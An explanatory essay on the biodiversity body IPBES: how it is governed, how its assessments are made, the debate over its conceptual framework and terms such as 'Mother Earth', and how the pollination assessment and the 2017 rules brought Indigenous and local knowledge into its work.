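# IPBES and the inclusion of plural knowledge systems and stakeholders in global assessment

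## How IPBES is organised and how it makes an assessment

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is an independent body through which governments commission reviews of existing knowledge about living nature, its decline and what people get from it. Founded in 2012, it has 153 member states and a secretariat in Bonn. Its main product is the assessment, a structured review of what is known on one question, which appointed experts write for decision makers. IPBES published an assessment of pollinators in 2016, a global assessment of biodiversity in 2019 and its most recent assessment, on business, in February 2026. It does no research of its own, and its findings are not binding.

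Most of IPBES's structure resembles that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate change since 1988. *The IPCC Experience and Lessons for IPBES* (Compagnon and Cramer, 2016) attributes this resemblance to UN member states' wish to keep some control over assessments that might have large consequences. IPBES differs most from the IPCC in whose knowledge it aims to use.

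### Founding and membership

*12th Session of the IPBES Plenary and Stakeholder Day* (2026), a report by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, begins its history of IPBES with the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment. That assessment ran from 2001 to 2005 and was the first broad scientific appraisal of the world's ecosystems and the services they provide. In January 2005 a conference in Paris proposed consultations on an international source of scientific expertise on biodiversity, and a steering committee with French support held regional meetings about this idea until 2007. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had begun its own follow-up to the Millennium Assessment, and the two efforts merged in 2008.

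Three meetings of governments and stakeholders followed, in Putrajaya, Nairobi and Busan. At Busan, in June 2010, delegates agreed to ask the UN General Assembly to have the new body set up, and that December the Assembly gave the task to UNEP. Governments then negotiated the body's functions and structure over two more sessions, and founded IPBES at the second, in Panama City in April 2012. Many of them wanted to decide everything by consensus, but in its report of the meeting IPBES notes one agreed exception, a vote on where to put the secretariat.

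Any UN member state can join IPBES by declaring that it intends to. In February 2026, the newest members were Malta, Cyprus, Rwanda, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia. In January 2026, President Trump announced that the United States would leave IPBES and 65 other international organisations, including the IPCC, according to Carbon Brief's *IPBES chair Dr David Obura* (2026). Obura had received no formal notice of the withdrawal when Dialogue Earth published *Trump abandons international climate, biodiversity and energy bodies*.

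### Who decides, who speaks and who watches

Member governments meet in the Plenary, the governing body, to decide on the budget, the work programme, the scope of each assessment and the wording of its summary. Because they decide by consensus, a single government can delay approval of a sentence in the summary.

Everyone else at the Plenary is an observer, including states that have not joined, UN agencies, and any organisation qualified in IPBES's field that has told the secretariat it wants to attend. These terms come from the founding text of 2012 (IPBES, 2020). In that text, governments left two wordings for Indigenous Peoples and local communities in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark wording that has not been agreed. One would admit their organisations, and the other their accredited representatives. ONet (2018), a network of IPBES's stakeholders, counted about 360 organisations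 with observer status by 2018. The Plenary welcomed 85 more in 2026, still under the interim admission procedure it adopted at its first session.

Observers can speak but cannot take part in decisions, and they normally wait until the states have spoken. The published IPBES rules of procedure make an exception for the European Union, which may speak in turn among the states and introduce proposals. A clause that would let it vote on behalf of its member states is still in brackets.

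Two smaller bodies work between sessions. The Bureau looks after administration. Its ten members, two from each of the five UN regions, are a chair, four vice-chairs and five other officers. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel (MEP), with 25 members, looks after the science. Member governments propose candidates for the MEP, the regions nominate them and the Plenary elects them, but under IPBES's *Guidance on nomination and selection of MEP members* (2017), members serve for their personal expertise and represent no region. IPBES (2025) warns prospective members that they will read hundreds of applications and large volumes of draft text. The MEP also picks the members of the task forces, which are standing groups of experts on particular jobs such as building capacity or working with Indigenous and local knowledge. IISD, the institute behind the Bulletin, reported that there were five task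 forces in 2021, when the Plenary approved their work plans.

In the founding text, governments gave this scientific side of IPBES the unusual task of exploring ways to bring different knowledge systems into the exchange between science and policy. A knowledge system is a body of knowledge together with the practices, institutions and standards by which its holders produce and check it. Academic ecology is one. IPBES groups many others under the term Indigenous and local knowledge (ILK), meaning the knowledge of nature that Indigenous Peoples and local communities have built up and passed on through living with it. The Plenary did not approve formal rules for using ILK until 2017, a year after the pollination assessment.

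Authors can draw on such knowledge by citing written sources. They can also co-produce knowledge, which means making it jointly with the people who hold it or will use it, from the framing of the question onwards. Scholars of science also use "co-production" in another sense, which Compagnon and Cramer take from the work of Sheila Jasanoff. In this sense, policy influences what becomes established knowledge and that knowledge in turn justifies policy, whether or not anyone has invited the holders or users of knowledge to take part.

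### One assessment, from request to approval

Governments make "requests" for assessments, while stakeholders may offer "inputs and suggestions". IPBES uses "stakeholders" to mean all those who can contribute to its work or use its results, other than member governments acting as such. The difference between the two kinds of submission is one of standing, because the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel (MEP) and the Bureau rank both in a single list, according to IPBES's guide to the production of assessments. A submission should cover the urgency of the problem, the literature available and the likely cost. A fishers' association can therefore propose a topic, but it is not entitled to a response. IPBES is now working out what to produce next, and its *Call for nomination of experts to participate in workshop* invited organisations as well as governments to nominate practitioners.

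During **scoping**, a group of experts drafts a document that sets the questions, chapters, methods, timetable and budget. This stage matters to outsiders because a question left out of the scope is hard to raise later. They can join an online consultation on their own initiative, if IPBES holds one, and can comment on the draft. For the business assessment, IPBES invited members, observers and other interested stakeholders to comment on the draft over six weeks (IPBES, 2021). The Plenary then goes through the document paragraph by paragraph and may approve it, refuse it, postpone the work or ask for more scoping.

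**Choosing the authors.** Under the procedures that IPBES adopted in January 2015, governments nominate experts and "relevant stakeholders" may present names, but the MEP may take no more than 20 per cent of its selection from the stakeholders' lists. The procedures define relevant stakeholders narrowly, as qualified scientific organisations, centres of excellence and institutions known for their expertise, including experts on Indigenous and local knowledge. A herder or a company's ecologist can also be nominated, but only if a government chooses to nominate them. Within these limits the MEP looks for a balance of regions, disciplines, genders and knowledge systems, and IPBES has a separate procedure for filling gaps when the nominations leave the team unbalanced.

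Two or three co-chairs run the assessment and give it 25 to 30 per cent of their working time. Coordinating lead authors are each responsible for a chapter and give 20 per cent, while lead authors write sections of a chapter and give 15 per cent. IPBES pays none of them, which favours people whose employer will cover the cost, and a university can do that more easily than a village council. Contributing authors have the least formal role. A lead author asks them to supply a passage, a graph or data, without nomination or a decision by the MEP.

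Assessment authors work mainly from peer-reviewed literature. They may use unpublished material and Indigenous and local knowledge if they justify it, state that it is unpublished and make it available to reviewers. Experts can send them material without being asked. The authors must set out conflicting views that have significant support, including minority opinions.

In the standard procedure, experts review the first draft for six to eight weeks. Governments and experts then review the second draft, together with the first draft of the summary for policymakers (SPM), for at least eight weeks. Only governments review the final SPM. Expert review is the most open stage, because reviewers select themselves and register on the website. Oppla's *External review of the IPBES monitoring assessment now live* (2025) relayed an invitation from IPBES to "practitioners and other knowledge holders"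 as well as scientists; that assessment was on a fast track, with one external review instead of two. Review editors ensure that authors consider every substantive comment, and IPBES later publishes the comments and replies. The business assessment drew more than 6,000 comments. But reviewers have to write in English and in a set format, so the review in effect consults people who already know how to comment on a technical draft. The authors also decide what to do with the advice.

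**Approval and acceptance.** Governments *approve* the finished report's summary for policymakers (SPM), discussing it line by line and agreeing on every sentence by consensus. They *accept* the chapters, often many hundreds of pages, as a comprehensive and balanced view of the subject, without discussing them line by line.

The line-by-line work is normally done in a smaller group that reports back to the Plenary. Co-chairs and coordinating lead authors sit on the podium, explain the evidence behind a finding and say whether a proposed rewording fits that evidence. Observers may attend, but IPBES bars the media and the use of social media. In Manchester in February 2026, the group on the business assessment met from Tuesday to Saturday, with evening sessions. Governments disagreed over passages on human rights, environmentally harmful finance and even citizen science, according to Earth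 Negotiations Bulletin. The Plenary approved the result on Sunday without further comment.

The authors check that the summary does not contradict the chapters. After the session, they edit the chapters to match the changes that governments made to the summary, but the procedures allow only the edits that consistency requires. The governments' wording therefore reaches the scientific text, and an observer who dislikes a change in the summary has no later stage at which to contest it.

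### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

People who study assessments usually judge them by their credibility, relevance and legitimacy, and governments wrote all three into IPBES's operating principles. An assessment is credible when its evidence and reasoning meet the standards of people competent to judge them. It is relevant when it answers questions that decision makers face, in time for them to use the answers. It is legitimate when the people affected by its findings regard the process as fair and believe that it took their values and knowledge seriously.

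Compagnon and Cramer hold that negotiators accept the IPCC's reports as a basis for policy because governments own the process. They also quote an older judgement that this ownership has sometimes hurt the panel's credibility, because many people see its summaries as political bargains. Line-by-line approval brings both effects to IPBES. It also secures legitimacy mainly among governments, whereas early critics of the design were concerned with its legitimacy among other people.

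### The case against an "IPCC for biodiversity"

Some scientists who campaigned for the new body had asked for a panel modelled on the IPCC. In August 2012, four months after the Panama City meeting, Esther Turnhout, a researcher on conservation policy at Wageningen University, and four colleagues argued that this would be a mistake. They wrote that the IPCC had recognised only peer-reviewed science as valid knowledge and had turned it into standardised reports. They argued that a similar biodiversity panel would suit natural scientists and national governments but leave out the farmers, fishers, businesses and Indigenous people whose daily decisions determine what happens to forests and rivers.

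Turnhout and colleagues expected this to cause practical harm. They pointed to hill farmers in the Andes, where new crops displaced the local knowledge that had kept yields steady for generations, then failed to deliver. They also gave examples of such knowledge helping. Anglers had made official water monitoring in Britain more realistic, and local knowledge had improved tiger counts in India. They wanted IPBES to check this knowledge rather than take it on trust, with different checks for different kinds of knowledge and with practitioners and people who know a place acting as peers alongside scientists. They preferred minority reports to a forced consensus.

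Two years later, *Towards a Reflexive Turn in the Governance of Global Environmental Expertise* (Beck, Borie, Chilvers and colleagues, 2014) widened the argument. Two of the five, Turnhout and Mike Hulme, were among its sixteen authors. The paper starts with how an expert body frames its problem. The IPCC had organised its work around global average temperature, and the paper argues that this steered policy towards better predictions and economic instruments, and away from adaptation and local action. It also concludes from "climategate", the release of climate scientists' e-mails in 2009, that public trust depends on how the people and institutions that speak for science behave, and that more consensus among experts will not restore it. The IPCC's reforms after the affair had made procedures clearer to the scientists and governments already involved.

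IPBES looked more promising to Beck and colleagues. Its founders had negotiated in relative openness and had refused to make peer-reviewed science the only standard. But governments were reluctant when stakeholders asked to be equal partners with a say in nominating experts. Beck and colleagues warned that governments would protect their influence through how experts were chosen and summaries were drafted, and that consensus would restrict the range of voices. The 20 per cent cap that governments wrote into the 2015 procedures fits that warning well.

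Their account of the IPCC is less convincing. They blame its framing for weak climate policy, but fossil-fuel interests and governments hostile to the findings also did much to weaken it, and Compagnon and Cramer describe both. The examples from 2012 are limited by their scale. Anglers on a river and trackers in a tiger reserve improved a local count that somebody could check on the spot, whereas a global assessment has to combine thousands of such cases into statements that 153 governments will sign. Beck and colleagues conceded that broad participation can conflict with scientific integrity. They left open whether IPBES could standardise knowledge enough to compare it while keeping the uncertainties, divergent world views and local knowledge that standardisation tends to remove.

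## The 2013 conceptual framework and its two vocabularies

IPBES faced this difficulty as soon as it began work, because governments wanted one conceptual framework for all its assessments. A conceptual framework lists what an assessment will cover, defines the terms and sets out how the things it lists affect one another. Without one, a team writing about African wetlands and a team writing about European farmland might use "benefit" or "driver" in different senses, and nobody could combine their findings. A framework also affects what authors look for, because they can easily overlook a cause it leaves out.

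*From the GBA to the IPBES* (Hrabanski and Pesche, 2015) compares the frameworks of earlier assessments. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1993 to 1995 used only scientific knowledge and a narrow framework from population and ecosystem ecology. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment linked biodiversity to human well-being through "ecosystem services", the benefits people obtain from ecosystems, such as food, flood control and places of spiritual importance. IPBES kept the main parts of this model, but its own framework, which governments adopted in December 2013, includes terms from other knowledge systems alongside scientific ones.

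### Six elements and the links between them

The framework consists of a diagram and an explanatory text. The diagram has six boxes, or elements, with headings in black that the drafters meant everyone to understand. Scientific terms are in green, and terms from other knowledge systems are in blue. *The IPBES Conceptual Framework* (Díaz, Demissew and colleagues, 2015) includes a simplified version of the diagram, in which only three boxes pair green terms with blue ones.

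| Element | What it covers | Scientific terms (green) | Terms from other knowledge systems (blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | The natural world, especially living things and their interactions | Biodiversity and ecosystems | Mother Earth; systems of life |
| Nature's benefits to people | Everything people get from nature, including harm | Ecosystem goods and services | Nature's gifts |
| Good quality of life | A fulfilled human life, which societies understand differently | Human well-being | Living well in balance with Mother Earth; living in harmony with nature |
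| Anthropogenic assets | What people have built, saved or learned, such as roads, money and knowledge | – | – |
| Institutions, governance and other indirect drivers | Laws, customs, markets and other ways in which societies organise themselves | – | – |
| Direct drivers | Whatever changes nature directly, from volcanic eruptions to pollution | – | – |

According to IPBES's *Conceptual Framework* page, "nature's contributions to people" has since replaced "nature's benefits to people". The blue terms are only examples. Under "nature", Díaz and colleagues also mention *tien-ti*, the Taoist idea of Heaven and Earth, and Pacific ideas of land, such as *vanua* and *whenua*, which include ancestors and deities. Japan proposed the phrase "living in harmony with nature" to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main UN treaty in this field, which adopted it as its vision.

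Arrows between the boxes show what affects what, and Díaz and colleagues illustrate them with sea fishing. The oceans contain more than 28,000 known fish species (nature). People use ports, processing plants and several million vessels (anthropogenic assets) to catch about 80 million tons a year (nature's benefits), and the protein improves their diet (good quality of life). Campaigns that promote eating fish raise demand. This demand, together with weak regulation and diesel subsidies (indirect drivers), encourages destructive fishing methods (direct drivers). Fish stocks then decline and catches shrink. In poorer countries the loss falls mostly on women and the poor, and some people hunt more wild mammals for meat instead, which spreads the damage inland.

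Most benefits need human effort as well as nature; fish, for example, must be caught before they can feed people. Díaz and colleagues also call this "co-production", adding a third sense to the two that scholars of assessments use. A fishing boat can belong in two boxes of the diagram, as an asset when it lands food and as part of a direct driver when it depletes a stock. Institutions are at the centre of the diagram because they influence nearly every other link. The remedies in the fishing example therefore begin with institutions, and include tighter control of quotas, marine reserves and recognition of the fishing rights of Indigenous and local peoples.

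The framework also distinguishes three kinds of value. Something in nature, such as a crop, has *instrumental* value as a means to an end. *Relational* value lies in a relationship that people care about for its own sake, such as farmers' attachment to an inherited way of life. *Intrinsic* value belongs to nature itself, whatever people think of it. The diagram has an oval for intrinsic value inside the nature box, but no arrow connects it to anything else.

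### From the Paris draft to Antalya

Maud Borie, then a doctoral student at the University of East Anglia, studied how IPBES arrived at this diagram. She published the study with Mike Hulme in 2015, and her 2016 thesis, *Between Nowhere and Everywhere*, gives the full account. She and Hulme had also co-written Beck's 2014 paper on the limits of expert consensus, so they were not neutral about what IPBES should become. Borie used documents, interviews and her observations of IPBES meetings. The participants she quotes on the negotiation are mainly scientists, and she takes Bolivia's position from its written proposal.

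In October 2012, UNESCO brought together 31 informally chosen experts in Paris, almost all of whom had doctorates. A small group with experience of earlier biodiversity assessments had written a paper to start the discussion. The Paris draft relied on ecosystem services and deliberately omitted intrinsic value. One participant explained to Borie that people have no way of engaging with any value nature may have beyond human perception. Scientists also wanted continuity with the Millennium Assessment and thought "services" was the most practical way to explain biodiversity to decision makers.

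IPBES put the draft online and received 27 written comments. India welcomed it, while some respondents from Germany, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Japan found it too utilitarian. Bolivia rejected it, with support from allied governments in the region. Its delegation, led by the anthropologist Diego Pacheco, objected that the draft expressed only the views of modern Western society and turned nature into a commodity. Bolivia, which had already passed a law on the rights of Mother Earth, made a counter-proposal that described Mother Earth as a living being with rights, which people must not treat as an object to exploit.

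Other parts of the counter-proposal came from Western social science. They drew heavily on the work of the American political economist Elinor Ostrom, with whom Pacheco had studied, on governance by many authorities at different levels. Bolivia wanted public bodies rather than private markets to deliver environmental goods. Each side thought the other's vocabulary was political. Scientists who favoured "ecosystem services" considered the term neutral, because people get things from nature under any economic system. Bolivia thought the term already treated nature as something to sell.

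After the Plenary met in Bonn in January 2013, the newly appointed scientific panel, the MEP, took over the drafting. It held a second workshop in Cape Town that August, chaired by panel members Sandra Díaz and Sebsebe Demissew. This time IPBES's members and observers nominated the experts, and Pacheco attended. Three participants represented Indigenous and local knowledge: a researcher at an Australian science agency, an official of the biodiversity convention and an official of the United Nations University. Borie doubts that their views of nature differed much from those of the other experts.

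At the start of the workshop, nature was in the middle of the diagram. Social scientists had argued since Paris that institutions such as rules and subsidies largely determine what happens to ecosystems, and by the end institutions were back in the centre. The vocabulary was harder to settle. A UNESCO official and several experts mediated between the two sides, and many participants found that they disagreed less than they had thought, but they still could not agree on a complete set of shared terms. One scientist complained to Borie that "nature's benefits" were just ecosystem services under another name. The drafters eventually let the elements be described in each knowledge system's own terms and colour.

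Governments adopted the framework in Antalya, Turkey, in December 2013. Pe'er (2013), a delegate of the Society for Conservation Biology, reported from the meeting in a blog post, *IPBES Day 1*, that Bolivia supported the framework but attacked IPBES's work programme as Western, colonialist and capitalist. IPBES had written the programme before the framework, and Pe'er conceded that the two did not fit. Bolivia had therefore secured its terms in the diagram, but not a work programme that matched them.

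### The comparison with the Rosetta Stone

A shorter paper, *A Rosetta Stone for Nature's Benefits to People* (Díaz, Demissew et al., 2015), compares the framework to the stone that enabled scholars to decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs. The stone carries a decree of 196 BC in two Egyptian scripts and in Greek. Scholars could read the Greek and use it as a key because all three texts had the same content. The comparison therefore works only if the green and blue terms in a box also mean roughly the same thing.

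"Biodiversity" and "Mother Earth" refer to different kinds of things. The glossary in the longer paper defines biodiversity as the variability among living organisms, including variety within species, between species and among ecosystems. This is a property that a place can have more or less of, so a biologist can report that a valley has lost a tenth of its species. The glossary describes Mother Earth as the entity that sustains all living things and with which people have a physical and spiritual bond. Mother Earth cannot be measured in that way, and a law that gives it rights does not give rights to variability.

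The two terms overlap in the places and creatures they cover. Clearing a forest usually reduces biodiversity and, on the Bolivian view, wrongs Mother Earth, so people with either outlook could oppose it. But they may disagree about how to repair the damage. Suppose a mining company clears one forest and restores another just like it. Biodiversity in the region may return to its old level, but if the first forest was part of a living being with rights, restoring the second does not undo the wrong of clearing the first.

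The underlying views of nature are partly compatible. Someone can count species and also believe that the land is sacred. The views conflict when a decision treats one piece of nature as a fair exchange for another. Other terms in the nature box are closer in meaning. "Ecosystems" and "systems of life" both refer to interacting living things, and the glossary includes people in both.

The diagram's layout makes translation harder. People who use the term Mother Earth include humanity in it, but the diagram puts nature in one box and human life in others. In *Enabling the IPBES conceptual framework to work across knowledge boundaries*, Dunkley, Baker and colleagues (2018) compared the adopted diagram with the Paris draft and concluded that the drafters had laid the Mother Earth terms over an existing scientific diagram without showing how those terms affect one another.

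IPBES has since given one of the blue terms a different meaning. Díaz and colleagues describe the Andean idea of living well in balance with Mother Earth as "cosmocentric", which their glossary defines as the opposite of human-centred. IPBES's classification of values, however, lists living in balance with Mother Earth among the human-centred values.

Borie and Hulme tested the framework against a less demanding standard, the sociologists' idea of a "boundary object". Different groups can work with such an object together although each understands it in its own way, as amateur collectors and professional zoologists might use the same museum specimen. The colours largely meet this standard, because they allowed Bolivia and the ecologists to accept one diagram and continue working. Borie also objected that two colours make science and Indigenous and local knowledge each look uniform, although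 Andean and Taoist ideas differ from each other and many scientists dispute the idea of ecosystem services. She suspected that the compromise had moved the conflict elsewhere.

Dunkley and colleagues set a stricter test, arguing that a boundary object must also suit the working needs of everyone who uses it and leave room for dissent. They find that the framework does neither, though their evidence comes from published literature rather than from watching people use it. Their criticism about dissent is hard to accept, since the drafters introduced the colours because they disagreed, and the colours show that disagreement openly. Their criticism about working needs is stronger, because IPBES explained how local knowledge would inform its assessments but said much less about what a herder or a fisher would gain from taking part.

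### Utility, vagueness and the case for a common diagram

In *The IPBES Conceptual Framework: An Unhelpful Start*, Maier and Feest (2016) urged IPBES to abandon the framework and begin again. They argued that it is not a scientific framework, because its purpose is to guide judgements about what is good and what people should do, and that it is too vague for this purpose. It refers to "solutions" but gives no standard for deciding what counts as a problem. It has no theory of a good life, and its only account of biodiversity is the treaty definition. Maier and Feest pointed out that variability alone cannot be what makes living nature valuable, because if it were, genetic engineers could improve the world by producing new variants.

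They also found the framework too closely tied to utility. Words such as "services" and "assets" describe nature in terms of what people want from it, and people want bad things as well as good ones. Economic measures can also miss what matters. The clean-up after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* was wrecked in 1967 may have raised Britain's national income, although the oil killed some 15,000 birds.

Maier and Feest's third objection concerns the pairing of science with Indigenous and local knowledge. They call it a category mistake to try to reconcile an answer to a question of fact, such as how wolves limit the number of elk, with an answer to a question of value, such as what the right number of wolves is. They were criticizing the Multiple Evidence Base, an approach recommended by Díaz and colleagues in which knowledge systems are set side by side and each system's claims are checked by its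 own standards.

These criticisms vary in strength. Maier and Feest exaggerate the framework's reliance on money. Díaz and colleagues write that income figures capture only a small part of well-being, and they doubt that putting a price on a sacred grove would help protect it. Maier and Feest also devote many pages to the environmental records of companies in a business council that works with IPBES, though those records have little bearing on the diagram.

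The wolf example makes the division between fact and value look neater than it is. Much local knowledge is factual, since people test what they know about medicinal plants and fishing materials by using them. The term "ecosystem services" also mixes fact and value, because calling an effect of nature a service implies that it is good for somebody. The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer, because authors can learn from the framework which causes to examine, but not how to weigh the loss of sacred land against a better harvest.

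Díaz and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that a full match between knowledge systems is probably impossible, and in the longer one they describe the division into green and blue as largely a working device. They argue that people can act together without agreeing on what nature is. Someone who sees fish as a gift and someone who sees them as an ecosystem service can both conclude that diesel subsidies have led to overfishing and take that finding to a government.

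A shared list of causes can also widen scientific inquiry. Díaz and colleagues noted that recent reviews of pollinator decline had focused on direct drivers such as habitat loss, pesticides and disease. Authors who followed the framework would also have to examine the policies behind these drivers and the changes practitioners had noticed.

The longer paper lists Pacheco among its more than eighty authors, which suggests that Bolivia's chief negotiator could accept the arrangement. Researchers have taken it up widely, and the database Scopus lists more than 2,000 citations of *The IPBES Conceptual Framework*, though citing the paper does not mean using the blue terms. The case for the arrangement is convincing for findings about causes, such as the effect of a subsidy on fish stocks. It is weaker for findings about value, because what a team says people lose when a forest disappears depends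 on whether the team starts from biodiversity or from Mother Earth.

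## The pollination assessment and the rules for Indigenous and local knowledge

The conceptual framework let authors use terms from several knowledge systems, but it did not set out how to collect or check what people outside science know. IPBES worked out how to do this during its first thematic assessment, on pollinators and food production, which governments also made the trial for Indigenous and local knowledge. Scoping began in 2013, and the Plenary approved the assessment in Kuala Lumpur in February 2016.

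### From a call for material to a chapter

The task force on Indigenous and local knowledge ran the trial, with UNESCO as its support unit. In IPBES's *Indigenous and local knowledge about pollination and pollinators associated with food production*, the task force said it wanted to help the assessment's authors find relevant knowledge and to test procedures that it would later propose to the Plenary. Members of the team recall in *Biocultural approaches to pollinator conservation* that four researchers, two of them Indigenous, made the plan one evening in Paris in June 2014 and decided to start with a workshop of knowledge holders.

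IISD reported that UNESCO also invited Indigenous peoples, beekeepers, honey producers and scientists to submit research projects and published or unpublished literature by 10 October 2014. The workshop was for people who had nothing in writing to submit.

The Guna people hosted the meeting in Panama City in the first week of December 2014. Phil Lyver, then a co-chair of the task force, told Future Earth's *Mātauranga* that the participants spent a long time introducing themselves, which scientists do not normally do at meetings. *A short analysis of two IBPES reports* (Bourdeix, 2017) counted seven case studies from six countries in the proceedings.

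IPBES had asked knowledge holders about pollination, which many of them do not treat as a separate category. The Guna speakers objected to the topic itself. "We do not see pollination as a separate theme," one of them told the workshop, explaining that trees, rivers, wind and people all take part in it.

Most of what they contributed went into a single chapter, on social and cultural values. Rosemary Hill, of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, led the writing with Peter Kwapong and Guiomar Nates-Parra. Hill, Kwapong and colleagues explain in *Biocultural diversity, pollinators and their socio-cultural values* (2016) that they searched the literature continent by continent, using regional words such as the Australian "sugar-bag" for wild honey. They added material from Panama and then searched again to fill the gaps. They marked a case example as "co-produced" only if it rested on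 direct contact with knowledge holders. In the last search they preferred peer-reviewed work, studies that compared many cases, and research that had involved knowledge holders. Much of the local knowledge in the chapter therefore came through scientists' publications.

Some findings are facts about insects. In 1977 and 1978 the Kayapó of Brazil and visiting entomologists collected stingless bees together. The Kayapó recognised 56 species and the entomologists 66, of which 11 were new to science. Others concern the effects of customs. In southern Madagascar, local taboos protect patches of forest scattered through farmland, and a spatial model indicated that bees from these patches pollinate crops across the whole landscape.

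From many such cases the authors concluded that cultural practices based on local knowledge help to keep pollinators abundant and diverse. They graded this conclusion "established but incomplete", the term IPBES uses when the evidence agrees but is limited. They also noted that some systems based on local knowledge had badly damaged biodiversity. At the end of the chapter they admitted that they had reached very few of the world's Indigenous and local peoples and had forced their stories into categories.

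### One claim followed through five tasks

The method behind this work is the Multiple Evidence Base, which Tengö, Brondizio and colleagues set out in *Connecting Diverse Knowledge Systems for Enhanced Ecosystem Governance* (2014). It treats Indigenous, local and scientific knowledge as parallel sources of evidence that cannot be judged by a single standard. The holders of each kind of knowledge first check their own claims, and then everyone examines together where the claims agree, complement one another or conflict.

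Three years later, *Weaving knowledge systems in IPBES, CBD and beyond* (Tengö, Hill and colleagues, 2017) divided the work into five tasks and traced the knowledge of Indonesian honey hunters through all of them. Among other things, the hunters had reported a taboo on felling trees where wild bees nest. Hill had led the pollination chapter, so the paper was in part a fairly severe review of her own work.

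*Mobilising* knowledge means putting it into a form that its holders can share. For example, a member of an Indigenous organisation and a researcher hosted a discussion on Belitung Island with eight honey hunters from four regions of Indonesia. The hunters described a taboo, the flowers that show when honey is ready and the songs needed for a successful harvest.

To *translate* is to make knowledge from each system understandable to people from the others. Knowledge holders and researchers presented the Belitung material together in Panama, where the assessment's authors could ask about it.

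To *negotiate* is to compare contributions and work out how they fit. The chapter's negotiation included experts on local knowledge but no honey hunters. The chapter identifies seven practices, including taboos, that honey hunters have in common and that help bees.

To *synthesise* is to build an account that everyone involved can accept for some purpose. Here that account was the summary for policymakers, which the honey hunters again had no part in producing. It recognised that their practices protect bees and recommended support for the land rights those practices depend on.

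To *apply* the result means to use it in decisions and return it to the people it came from. The honey hunters received the report of the Panama workshop, and the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity considered the summary in December 2016.

According to the sources that Hill and Kwapong's team cite, people on Belitung use the forest under a custom in which a village authority mediates between them and the local spirits. In the summary, the taboo became a practice that protects bees, which an ecologist could test and a minister could support. The honey hunters may have been happy with that, particularly the part about land, but nobody asked them whether the seven practices fairly described what they do.

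Tengö and colleagues compare this with a plan under the biodiversity convention on the customary use of wildlife and plants. For that plan, communities in several countries trained their own researchers, gathered evidence through interviews and village walks, and sent representatives to the negotiations. The knowledge holders stayed involved to the end, but the process took almost ten years and they had to raise part of the money themselves. An assessment that governments want within three years can work this way only if someone starts gathering the knowledge long before it begins. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Towards solving a key puzzle in the IPBES* (2017) criticizes IPBES for not acknowledging the time and cost of this early work.

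### The approach of March 2017

The Plenary turned the lessons of the trial into a formal approach in Bonn in March 2017. According to IPBES's *Report of the Plenary* (2017), governments called it a first step that they would evaluate later. They also defined three groups of people. *Knowledge holders* live within the knowledge system of their own people or community. *Indigenous and local knowledge experts* come from such communities and also know the wider issues. *Experts on Indigenous and local knowledge* know the subject but may be outsiders, such as anthropologists. The distinction matters because IPBES can fill its teams with outside experts and still report that it has included expertise on local knowledge.

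During scoping, IPBES and the communities are meant to define the problem together, through online consultation and, if there is money, a workshop. Governments suggested three groups of questions: what Indigenous peoples and local communities contribute to nature, what undermines these contributions, and which policies would strengthen them. Authors can adapt the list. None of the suggested questions covers harm caused by local practices, although the pollination assessment had found such cases.

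Governments asked for "appropriate representation" in the choice of authors but set no number. The selected experts on local knowledge from all the chapters form a liaison group, which drafts the key questions, brings the local knowledge together and checks that the assessment reflects it. Representation was still poor in 2020, when Hill, Adem and colleagues published *Working with indigenous, local and scientific knowledge in assessments of nature* and suggested that IPBES try selection criteria other than scientific excellence. Bolivia's negotiator, Diego Pacheco, was a co-author of the paper.

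IPBES issues an online call for contributions while the authors gather evidence. Authors can use literature, maps and databases, as well as songs, dances, rituals and artworks, as long as there is a record that others can find and cite. An elder's spoken account, for example, must first be written down or recorded. For knowledge that nobody has recorded, IPBES relies on partner organisations to hold local workshops.

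Communities then comment on the drafts, online and in dialogue workshops where they can question the authors directly. Hill, Adem and colleagues note that Indigenous peoples and local communities take part as observers when the summary is approved. After the assessment is finished, IPBES is supposed to bring the results back to them in a form they can use.

The approach also contains a rule on *free, prior and informed consent*, the principle that a community can agree to or refuse anything outsiders want to do that affects it. The community must decide without pressure, before the work starts and with a full account of what will follow. IPBES commits to seeking this consent "as appropriate" before it uses Indigenous and local knowledge, and to avoiding activities that would undermine the rights of Indigenous peoples.

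The pollination chapter applies the principle to its opening image, a picture of a *mola*, a cloth embroidered with bee and butterfly spirits. The image belongs to the Guna collectively, and their General Congress authorised its use. The congress had previously fined a company that used Guna imagery to sell cocoa products, and negotiated a share of the profits.

Few communities have a body that can answer so clearly for everyone, and the words "as appropriate" leave IPBES to judge when it needs to ask. The rule is also hard to apply to knowledge already in print. The pollination chapter uses South American honey myths that Claude Lévi-Strauss analysed in 1966, and it is unclear whose consent an author citing him today should seek.

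### Who checks a claim, and what happens when claims conflict

In the 2017 approach, governments accepted that many local knowledge systems have their own ways of testing claims. Hill, Adem and colleagues list long experience, review by recognised experts within the community, and collective procedures for weighing what people report.

A claim's authority can also depend on who makes it. In some societies, a person's authority to speak comes from an unbroken line of teachers or from a dream, and some knowledge is reserved for particular members of the community. A reviewer in another country could not check such a claim without breaking the rules that govern it. Tengö and colleagues therefore propose that elders and other recognised knowledge holders decide what is valid and relevant, and what they are willing to share.

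An assessment often does not need to test sacred claims in order to use the knowledge that accompanies them. The Kawaiwete of the southern Amazon name 37 species of stingless bee and 28 kinds of tree in which the bees nest. They also believe that a powerful being protects the bees and may send illness to anyone who collects honey without respect and silence. An entomologist can check the species and the trees, and an anthropologist can find out whether people do keep silent. Neither can test whether the being exists, but the assessment can still report that people who believe in it handle bees with care.

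The hard cases arise when local knowledge and science conflict. Tengö and colleagues found that many contradictions disappear once people compare the scale of their observations. For example, a farmer may correctly report that bees have vanished from one valley while a survey correctly finds steady numbers across the province. Disagreements about causes and remedies tend to last longer. SwedBio, a programme at the Stockholm Resilience Centre that helped develop the Multiple Evidence Base, advises authors to keep these disagreements in the text. It warns against using experimental science to validate local knowledge, and against playing down differences to reach consensus, which usually favours the stronger party.

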